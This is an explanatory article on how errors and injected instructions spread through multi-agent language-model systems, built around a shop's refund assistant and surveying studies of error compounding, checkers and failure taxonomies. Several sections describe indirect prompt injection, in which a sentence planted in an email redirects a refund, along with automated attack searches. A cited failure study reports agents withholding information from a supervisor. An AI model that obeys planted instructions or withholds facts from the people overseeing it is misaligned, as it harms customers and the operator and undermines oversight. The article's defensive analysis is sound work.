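# Error compounding and injected instructions in multi-agent language-model systems, and when to add an agent

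## What is a multi-agent system, and what can pass between its agents?

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which two or more language-model agents work on one task and exchange messages or files, each agent working from its own body of text. Companies build such systems for research, programming and customer service. Anthropic's *Multi agent research system*, for instance, describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and then creates further agents that search in parallel. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

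When agents divide the work, each one starts from what another agent wrote, so an early mistake can end up in the final result, as can an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page or email one of the agents read. Both risks matter when deciding whether a task needs a second agent or whether one agent with more tools would do, a decision that comes before most of the engineering.

### One agent and its loop

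An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to search, query a database or send an email. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output, usually the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier output.

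Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three short equations. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which at the start holds only the task. Then:

- action: αₜ = π(*h*ₜ)
- observation: *o*ₜ = *E*(αₜ)
- new history: *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (αₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here π is the decision function, which the language model supplies, *E* is the environment that returns the tool call's result, and ⊕ means "append". The system shortens the history when it exceeds the model's limit. The third equation matters most for what follows because it adds whatever a tool returns to the history, and the next decision depends only on the history.

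Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that reads customer emails, looks up accounts and issues refunds. A customer writes that she ordered two lamps for $140, one arrived cracked, and she would like $70 back. If the assistant is a single agent, it reads the email into its context, then calls the account tool, which adds the order record to the context. When it calls the refund tool for $70, the customer's original sentence is still in the context, a few hundred words back.

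### Two agents and a handoff

Now the shop rebuilds the assistant as three agents. A reader opens each email and summarizes it. A researcher takes the summary, looks up the account and adds what it finds. An actor takes the researcher's note and issues the refund. All three may run on the same model, but they are separate agents because each has its own context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines multi-agent systems as model instances with separate conversation contexts "coordinated through code". Often the code just copies one agent's output into another agent's input, and the point where it does so is the handoff. An agent that only reviews its own work has no handoff, so Kim and colleagues count it as a single agent.

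The message one agent hands to another is much shorter than the material the sender had. In a customer-support example from Anthropic, an order lookup returns more than 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), and the agent that runs it passes on the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. The reduction can be larger in research systems, where Anthropic reports agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

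Builders want this compression because models recall details less accurately as their context grows, so a short, clean context can work better than a long, cluttered one. But a summary also omits details, and the receiver can't tell which. Kim and colleagues treat this loss as an unavoidable result of coordination, since a team has to compress into messages what a single agent would keep as one continuous record. Anthropic compares it to the children's game of telephone. In the shop, the actor may have only forty words to work from. If those words leave out that only one lamp broke, the actor can't recover that fact from its context. The shop could give the actor a tool for opening the original email, but then the agent that pays out money would again be reading text written by strangers.

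A handoff can also happen through shared storage. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes systems in which agents read and write a common database, file system or document, with no intermediary relaying information between them. A note that the reader agent leaves in a customer's record can reach another agent hours later through an ordinary account lookup.

### Five arrangements

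Systems also differ in which agents send messages to which others. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent receives its task from another agent and reports back to it. Kim and colleagues, whose experiments supply many of the measurements in this field, compare five arrangements. In the table, *n* is the number of agents, *k* the maximum number of steps each may take, *r* the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, and *d* the number of rounds of debate.

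| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | How the answer comes about | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One loop runs to the end | *k* |
| Independent workers | Each worker to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs together | *nk* |
| Central orchestrator | Orchestrator to subagents and back | The orchestrator reviews and combines | *rnk* |
| Peers | Every agent to every other | Debate until the agents agree | *dnk* |
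| Hybrid | Orchestrator and subagents, plus some peer messages | The orchestrator combines after peer exchange | *rnk*, plus the peer exchanges |

In Kim and colleagues' experiments with "independent workers", the aggregator concatenates the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. They chose this design to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of checking. Its error figures probably do not apply to a system that adds a majority vote.

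The refund assistant fits none of the five arrangements because its reader, researcher and actor form a chain. Each agent gets only what the previous one wrote, and no agent sees both the email and the refund. If the shop added an orchestrator to assign the work and review each result, the system would have the central arrangement. With independent workers, three agents would each read the whole email and propose a refund amount, and the aggregator would list all three amounts.

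Other sources classify multi-agent systems differently. Anthropic's categories include an orchestrator pattern much like the one above, a generator paired with a verifier, long-lived teams that take tasks from a queue, a message bus that routes events to the agents that subscribe to them, and the shared store. Because the labels differ between sources, it is safer to ask which agents in a system read text written by which others. How much each arrangement gains or loses against a single agent depends heavily on the task.

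### A misread amount and a planted instruction

Two things can go wrong in the shop that look nearly alike from the actor's end.

In one case the reader misstates an amount, summarizing the lamp email as a request for $140. The researcher finds an order for $140, which seems to confirm the figure, and the actor refunds all of it. The researcher and the actor both do their jobs properly given what they receive.

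In the other case, an email that looks like an ordinary complaint also contains a sentence meant for the software, directing the refund to an account other than the one on file. The reader lists this among the customer's requests. The actor receives only the reader's summary, as relayed by the researcher, and sends the refund to a stranger. This can happen even if the reader misreads nothing, because an accurate summary of the email would mention the other account.

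The planted sentence is an injected instruction, and the attack is called prompt injection. The injected text makes a model follow an instruction that its user or operator did not give. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model through the conversation context. Security researchers call the injection direct when users themselves type the overriding text. They call it indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, which is the kind that matters here. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.

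OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards, and who deals all day with people who may be trying to mislead them. The comparison captures the incentives well but the mechanism less well, because a human clerk, unlike an agent, has little trouble telling a customer's letter from a boss's memo.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell them apart

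Before each step, software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens for the language model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only markers inside that sequence separate the parts. The model processes all of it through the same mechanism. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes current models in the same way.

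Older technologies had this weakness and got rid of it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller could whistle commands at the switch. A new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Similarly, a programmer can pass a customer's input to a database as a parameter, which the database engine will never run as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they don't separate data from instructions internally and only predict the next token.

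Models receive labels that mark the source of each piece of text, and they are trained to give tool results less authority than the user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly these labels affect the way models represent text internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of four open models. They used identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. The probes still assigned a 76 to 88% probability to its being user text, and never more than 20% to its being tool output. The style of the text therefore had more effect than its label. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for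 every model.

There is a theoretical argument too. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well any procedure could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. A TV of 0.9 would leave an error rate of 5%. Perfect recovery therefore requires zero overlap. At the model's input layer there is always some, since the word "refund" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the decisions form, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and cite successful attacks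 as support. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, and is silent on how often a given model will fail. It also leaves out systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides which tool calls to allow.

Changing the model itself can make injected instructions less likely to succeed. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) altered several small open models so that every token has a different representation when it appears in data than when it appears in an instruction. Without any training against attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The method needs the surrounding system to declare which text is data, which is awkward at a handoff because the note the actor receives is its task but also partly paraphrases a stranger's email.

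The misread amount and the planted instruction therefore reach the actor in the same way, as plausible sentences in a message it is supposed to act on.

An attacker chooses an injected instruction for what it will achieve and can revise it. Mistakes may also follow a pattern, as when a reader repeatedly confuses order totals with part refunds, but nobody chose that confusion for its effect, and it will not change when the shop adds a check. Hofer and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the system works, including its tools and message formats, and they model the attack as a search for the text most likely to produce the desired action. Their best automated search succeeded in 45.2% of cases against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and in about 5% against GPT-5. Injections tuned on the small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so adapting an attack requires some access to the target.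 Adapting also leaves traces, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

An email-reading agent's error rate on last month's emails is a decent guide to its error rate on next month's, but its record against a fixed list of injections is a much weaker guide to how it will do against an attacker who has studied the list.

### Another agent, or more tools

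The shop could have kept a single agent and given it better tools, such as an account lookup that returns three lines instead of the full order history. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. It says a single agent starts to struggle at roughly 15 to 20 tools, and even then it recommends first letting the agent look up tools as it needs them. In guidance published in October 2026, Anthropic went further, advising developers that merging subagents back into the main agent can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

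Security, however, is a reason to split the work between agents. David C endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A shop would not let anyone who emails it issue refunds, so an agent that reads those emails should not have the refund tool. The one-agent assistant breaks this rule. The three-agent version seems to obey it, since the reader agent can't issue refunds, but the actor agent still works from text that originated in the customer's email. Whether the split protects the shop depends on what the agents can pass to each other.

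## How does one agent's error reach the final answer?

A first estimate comes from the product rule, which engineers also know as Lusser's law. If a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, then the whole task succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ.

O'Reilly, a technical publisher, applies the rule to chains of agents. If each agent does its part correctly 98% of the time, a chain of three succeeds 94.1% of the time, a chain of five 90.4%, and a chain of ten 81.7%. By this estimate, the shop's three-agent assistant would get about one refund in seventeen wrong.

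Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around and solve for *H*, the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success drops below one half at step 69, and at 99.9% it does so at step 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy makes the feasible task ten times as long, which is why small differences between models matter so much in long tasks.

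### Counting steps rather than agents

O'Reilly's exponent is the number of agents, but each agent runs in a loop and may take dozens of steps before it hands anything over, so a single agent compounds its own errors too. Suppose a refund takes 12 steps at 99% accuracy each. One agent completes it correctly 88.6% of the time. Three agents splitting the same work need extra steps to write and read the handoff notes. If the two handoffs add four steps, the success rate is 85.1%. Under the product rule, then, splitting the work lowers the success rate only by adding steps, and the drop is much smaller than a comparison of *p* with *p*³ suggests.

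Sinha and colleagues measured how a single model's errors build up over a very simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

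Accuracy on each turn also declined as the run went on, whereas the rule assumes a constant *p*. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With an entirely correct record, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong totals into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. The 2025 models that reasoned at length before answering were largely free of it, and GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. For models without such reasoning, self-conditioning might be an argument for handoffs, since the next agent starts without the record of earlier mistakes. However, they tested only single models, and a handoff can still pass a wrong total to the next agent.

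### Where the product rule fails

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the rule with the results of 23,392 runs by ten models on realistic tasks. The models' average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The long tasks were about four times the length of the short ones. The rule overestimates the success rate of one model, Qwen3 30B, on long tasks, predicting 33.0% when the observed rate was 22.2%. But it underestimates the ten-model average on those tasks, predicting about 34% when the observed rate was 50.5%.

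*Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. This is probably true of agents, but it can't push the success rate below the product rule's prediction. Under that rule, one mistake is enough to fail a task, so further mistakes in the same run don't lower the success rate. If mistakes cluster in a few runs, more runs have none. In the extreme case, where all steps succeed or fail together, a chain of any length succeeds with probability *p*. The success rate can fall below the rule's prediction only if later steps are riskier even in runs with no mistake so far, perhaps because the context has grown or because longer tasks have harder steps.

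Evidence conflicts on whether an agent's risk of failure rises during a task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of a long run and 0.44 in the last third. Ord had earlier proposed that the risk stays constant, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he says he now thinks it declines, so that agents do better on very long tasks than his first model implied. Both may be right, because the first result averages over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, while Ord's concerns only runs that have not yet failed. The runs that last longest may also be the ones on easier tasks.

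Recovery matters more than any of this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*. A contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or turns into a failure with probability *b*. The average number of steps before failure is then

*T* = (*r* + *b*) / (*qb*) + 1/*b*.

With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, an agent that never recovers lasts 53 steps on average. Halving its error rate raises the average to 87 steps. Keeping the original error rate but giving the agent a 20% chance of recovering at each step raises it to 187.

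Most recent work suggests that real agents seldom recover from their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a set of 2,518 recorded runs in which an agent rarely noticed its mistakes, and the first error often went unrepaired. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on long tasks more to agents not noticing their errors than to how often they make them. However, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examines 36 command-line tasks and finds that in 39 to 44% of the successful runs, the agent made an error, noticed it and repaired it. This isn't a recovery rate, because it leaves out failed runs. Errors are also easier to notice on a command line, which usually returns an error message after a faulty command. An agent that receives a fluent but wrong summary from another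 agent gets no such signal.

### A false number in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false numbers through a chain much like the shop's. (A hallucination is a model's fluent statement that has no basis in fact.) A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's financial filings, an analyst computes ratios and yearly changes from them, a writer describes the analysis in a few hundred words, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings, and each later agent receives only the previous agent's text.

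In a test on 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers just after the researcher agent's step. They moved amounts up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, a report on Boeing, they changed the cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer agent attributes the higher costs to supply-chain disruptions. By the time the reviewer agent approves the analysis as well reasoned, the report contains a calculation and an explanation that are consistent with the false figure.

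Errors became harder to spot as they passed from agent to agent. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false numbers in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Most of the drop came at the first two handoffs, when the analyst turned figures into calculations and the writer turned those calculations into prose.

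In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar put an automatic checker at each handoff to compare the numbers with reference values. They report that the checker missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors at the three handoffs, a share they call the escape probability. They conclude from the last figure that an error embedded in prose is nearly impossible to recover.

Their other measurements suggest a less severe interpretation. Each escape probability is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. The table shows the reported figures beside the share of errors still present in the text each checker read. The last column is the second column divided by the third.

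| Handoff | Caught, of all 346 errors | Still in the text | Escape probability | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 96.8% | 24.6% | about 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 70.2% | 48.3% | about 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 89.3% | about 43% |

Of the 89.3% counted as "escaped" at the last boundary, about 75 percentage points were errors that had already disappeared. Prose still makes checking harder, because the share of remaining errors that the checker catches falls from about three quarters to under half, but this drop is far smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

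The three probabilities also don't multiply as the paper's model requires. Their product is 10.6%, but 23.1% of the errors got past all three checkers. An error that one checker missed, for instance because an agent had changed its format, was more likely to get past the next one too, so the product rule's independence assumption fails again for the checks.

Without any checks, 60.7% of the false numbers were still in the final report. The largest drop, from 92.2% to 65.9%, came when the writer condensed the analysis. Many errors therefore never reach the end of a chain, even though no agent with access to the filings has corrected them. Some probably disappear because the number wasn't important enough to include in a short report, a case the product rule ignores. But the count works by matching numbers, so it would miss a conclusion that stayed in the report after the false number behind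 it was dropped. The share of errors that still affected the report could be higher than 60.7%.

Singh and Pawar planted fairly large numerical errors in a strictly linear chain run by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were well behind the best models of 2026.

### Chains in which the score improved

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also ran models one after another, but found that average hallucination scores improved along the chain. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

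Jamshidi and colleagues call the ratio of the last score to the first an amplification factor, and it is 0.644 in the three-agent chains. The 17-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues report for independent workers compares a whole system with a single agent, so the two numbers do not contradict each other.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims from one agent to the next. Later agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% in place as hallucinations and made 7.3% worse. They deleted another 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they "corrected" something that had been right. Those last two figures help explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even though the hallucination score improved, since an agent can improve that score by saying less.

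A larger problem with the headline result is that the falling score could reflect the difference between the models as much as any effect of passing the answer along. The models apparently always worked in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last, because GPT-5.3's average score across the 500 chains is identical to the first agents' average, and Llama's is identical to the third agents'.

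A smaller test in the same paper varied the order of the agents. Chains that ended with Llama had final hallucination scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it did better when it had other agents' drafts to work from. It improved by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the drop in the main result. The test also gives reason to doubt the score, because factual accuracy was lowest in the chains with the lowest hallucination scores and highest in those with the highest.

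The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a later agent can read | Only the previous agent's text | The original question and all earlier answers |
| Where the facts are | In a filing that only the first agent sees | Largely in the models' general knowledge |
| Which errors count | 346 planted false numbers | Whatever the models get wrong by themselves |
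| What the score records | Whether each false number is still there | The average over all claims in an answer |

These differences probably explain most of the conflict. A model can use what it learned in training to correct a mistaken claim about photosynthesis, but not one about Boeing's costs if it has never seen the filing. The scoring adds to the conflict, because an average over all claims can improve while one particular falsehood survives. Nobody has run the same chain twice and changed only what the later agents can see, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Until someone tests it, the shop should assume the worse case for its refund assistant, because the assistant's actor has no access to the email and can't know from general knowledge how many lamps broke.

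### Predicting where an error will go

In one experiment, errors did far more damage when no agent had a correct copy of the input to compare them with. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of multi-agent system, including chains, debates, votes and hierarchies. When every agent that read the shared task input received the same error, accuracy averaged over the six systems fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, average accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points.

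Yu and colleagues wanted to predict such effects from measurements of individual agents. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), starts by running a system twice on the same question, the second time with an error planted in one place and everything else unchanged. Another language model, which they call the observer, compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. The clean run doesn't have to be correct, since REPA measures how much the planted error changes these inputs and outputs.

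The next step is to fit two matrices for each agent *v*:

- input: **x**ᵢₙ = *A*ᵥ **f**ᵥ
- output: **x**ₒᵤₜ = *M*ᵥ **x**ᵢₙ

Here **f**ᵥ lists the changes that could reach the agent from the planted error and from earlier agents' outputs. *A*ᵥ describes how these changes combine in what the agent reads, and *M*ᵥ describes how strongly the agent's output responds to the combination. Yu and colleagues estimate *A*ᵥ and *M*ᵥ by ridge regression, a form of curve fitting that keeps the coefficients small, and they allow no negative values.

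Finally, they calculate how the planted error affects the whole system. They calculate the first agent's expected output change, feed that into the next agent's matrices, and continue in the order in which the system runs. Along a chain, the responses multiply. Suppose, on a single scale, that the shop's reader passes on 80% of a change, the researcher 50% and the actor 90%. Then 36% of the original change reaches the refund. If an error can take several routes to the final answer, the contributions from those routes are added. Unlike the product rule, which multiplies chances of success, REPA multiplies how strongly each agent passes on a change, so it can represent agents that dampen or enlarge an error.

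On questions not used for fitting, REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly an error would affect the output. The rank correlation with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ordering, averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models. Direct regression, which predicts the final output from the planted error without using the steps between, averaged 0.47. The structure of the system evidently contains information that direct regression misses.

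REPA is much worse at predicting how large an effect will be. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The measurement is also flawed, because the observer in the prediction experiments received a description of the planted error and an instruction to disregard it. This could have made its scores more regular than a blind comparison would. REPA predicts a change in content, which may or may not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

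Yu and colleagues then used the fitted responses to decide where to intervene. In one test, they disabled some agents' functions and let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions. Restoring the agent REPA chose raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the intact system's 0.32. In another test, they gave retrieved documents to one agent that REPA had selected. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, with 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens, and accuracy was slightly better on one model, clearly better on another and worse on the third.

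This test used clean inputs, so the 19-point gain comes from supplying useful evidence at one point in the system and doesn't measure how well REPA undoes an error that is already spreading. Yu and colleagues also didn't report what happens when the same documents go to one agent picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to REPA's choice of agent and how much to the documents.

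### What goes wrong in ordinary runs

Planting errors in a system shows how a mistake spreads, but not which mistakes multi-agent systems make on their own. The standard reference for those is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed, mainly at UC Berkeley, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025).

Six experts read 150 records of complete runs from five multi-agent systems, with records averaging over 15,000 lines each. They began without a list of expected failures and added categories until new records showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labeled small batches independently and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 language model labeled most of the full collection of 1,642 runs from seven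 systems, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories:

- **System design**, 44.2% of recorded failures. Agents repeat steps they have already completed (15.7%), don't recognize that the task is finished (12.4%) or depart from the task's requirements (11.8%).
- **Misalignment between agents**, 32.3%. Agents act against their own stated reasoning (13.2%), drift away from the task (7.4%) or press on with a guess when they should ask (6.8%).
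- **Verification**, 23.5%. Agents check the result wrongly (9.1%), check it incompletely or not at all (8.2%), or stop too early (6.2%).

The percentages are shares of all the failures recorded, and one run can contain several. They also don't separate failures caused by having several agents from those a single agent could also make, such as repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning. The two types that most resemble a bad handoff, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3% of the total. In one such case, an agent operating a phone app had read that the username must be a phone number but told its supervisor only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the two kept trying with an email address.

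That small share doesn't show that handoffs are safe, because MAST records only what annotators can see in a run. When four agents in turn accept a false figure, annotators see no disagreement or breakdown, and may record only a missing check at the end.

The models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025. About 44% of the runs used GPT-4o, and the rest used GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. The failure rates of 41 to 86.7% that Cemri and colleagues report for the seven systems are therefore weak evidence about systems built on current models. The categories have held up better than the rates. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) introduces a method that derives a separate list of failures for each system, but still finds MAST a strong baseline. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211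 failed runs into six broad categories, all of which appear in a sample of 50 runs. A few broad kinds of failure seem to be common and many others rare, and misreading a tool's output is among the rarest.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and compared failed runs with successful ones. Repeated steps were again the most common fault, but they probably did little harm, since with Gemini 3 Flash they appeared in more than half of both the successful and the failed runs. Incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones, appearing in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%.

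## What stops an error from being passed on?

A check at a handoff helps only if it catches errors the sending agent missed, lets most correct results through, and costs less than the errors it prevents. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 60 of every 1,000 refunds wrong, close to the one in seventeen the product rule predicts. The shop adds a check that catches 75% of the wrong refunds and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The check stops 45 errors and misses 15. It also rejects 47 of the 940 correct refunds, so slightly more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

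Whether the shop gains depends on prices. Let *e* be the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate. *L* is the loss from a wrong refund, *R* the cost of handling a rejected one, and *K* the cost of running the check once. If an employee settles every rejected case correctly, the average gain per refund is

*G* = *ec*(*L* − *R*) − (1 − *e*)*fR* − *K*.

With *L* = $30, *R* = $4 and *K* = $0.05, the same check gives very different results at two error rates:

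| Per 1,000 refunds | 60 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 45 | 7.5 |
| Correct refunds rejected | 47 | 49.5 |
| Losses avoided | $1,350 | $225 |
| Employee time | $368 | $228 |
| Running the check | $50 | $50 |
| Net gain | $932 | −$53 |

The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.3%, so a check that pays for itself today may not after the shop moves to a better model. If a wrong refund cost $3,000, though, the check would pay for itself even at one error in 9,000.

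### Reviewers that share the author's mistakes

An added check is useful to the extent that it catches errors every earlier check missed. If the shop adds another check that also catches 75% of errors, independently of the existing one, about 4 of the 15 remaining errors get through. If the new check misses the same errors as the old one, all 15 get through, and the shop has more false rejections. The numerical checkers in Singh and Pawar's chain fell between these two cases.

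A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author has the same training, so it probably has the same gaps in its knowledge and reads an ambiguous sentence the same way. If the reader agent took "two lamps for $140" as the amount requested, another copy of the model could easily do the same. The reviewer often also sees the author's explanation, which can make a wrong answer look well reasoned.

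Using another company's model as a checker offers limited protection, because it can make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Two models would probably agree less often on a wrong refund amount, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers.

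Self-review is weaker still when the error is worded persuasively. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in three multi-agent systems and had each agent review its own message before sending it. When the claim looked like a routine instruction, the final result was free of it in only 5.0%, 5.8% and 0.8% of runs. Self-review may work better against ordinary mistakes, which aren't deliberately worded to look legitimate.

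Shared habits may also cause problems when no single agent makes an obvious mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the group. Agents that run on the same model probably have the same quirks.

### A checker that cannot be persuaded

Some checks work regardless of how convincing a message sounds. In the programming language Lean, for example, a computer verifies every step of a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* above 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right and nothing checked them, then by the product rule the whole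 proof would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the theorem stays on the list of unfinished work.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the project with 1,000 agents. They received 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, along with 47 smaller results from the earlier project. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. A grader checked every proof that an agent submitted to the shared collection. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the earlier project and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

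Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In the September project, the agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's, according to Anthropic's technical note. A badly chosen intermediate statement can waste effort, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean verifies the whole chain of reasoning. Lean can't catch a mistake in how the final theorem itself is worded. Humans wrote that one line, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

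A proof checker also doesn't keep agents organized. Several early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records how theorems depend on each other and which ones are ready to prove.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the same theorem. Lean's logical definition of one text operation gave a different result from the compiled code, and this contradiction could be used to prove anything. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs. The false proof works only if Lean's compiler is also assumed to be correct, which anyone can see by listing the proof's assumptions.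 Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rely on that assumption.

The shop could write simple checks in ordinary code, but it would have to choose them carefully. A rule that no refund may exceed the order total would still allow the mistaken $140 refund. If customers instead selected the damaged item on a web form, a program could look up its price and calculate the $70 refund, so the reader's summary would no longer affect the amount.

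### Voting on very small steps

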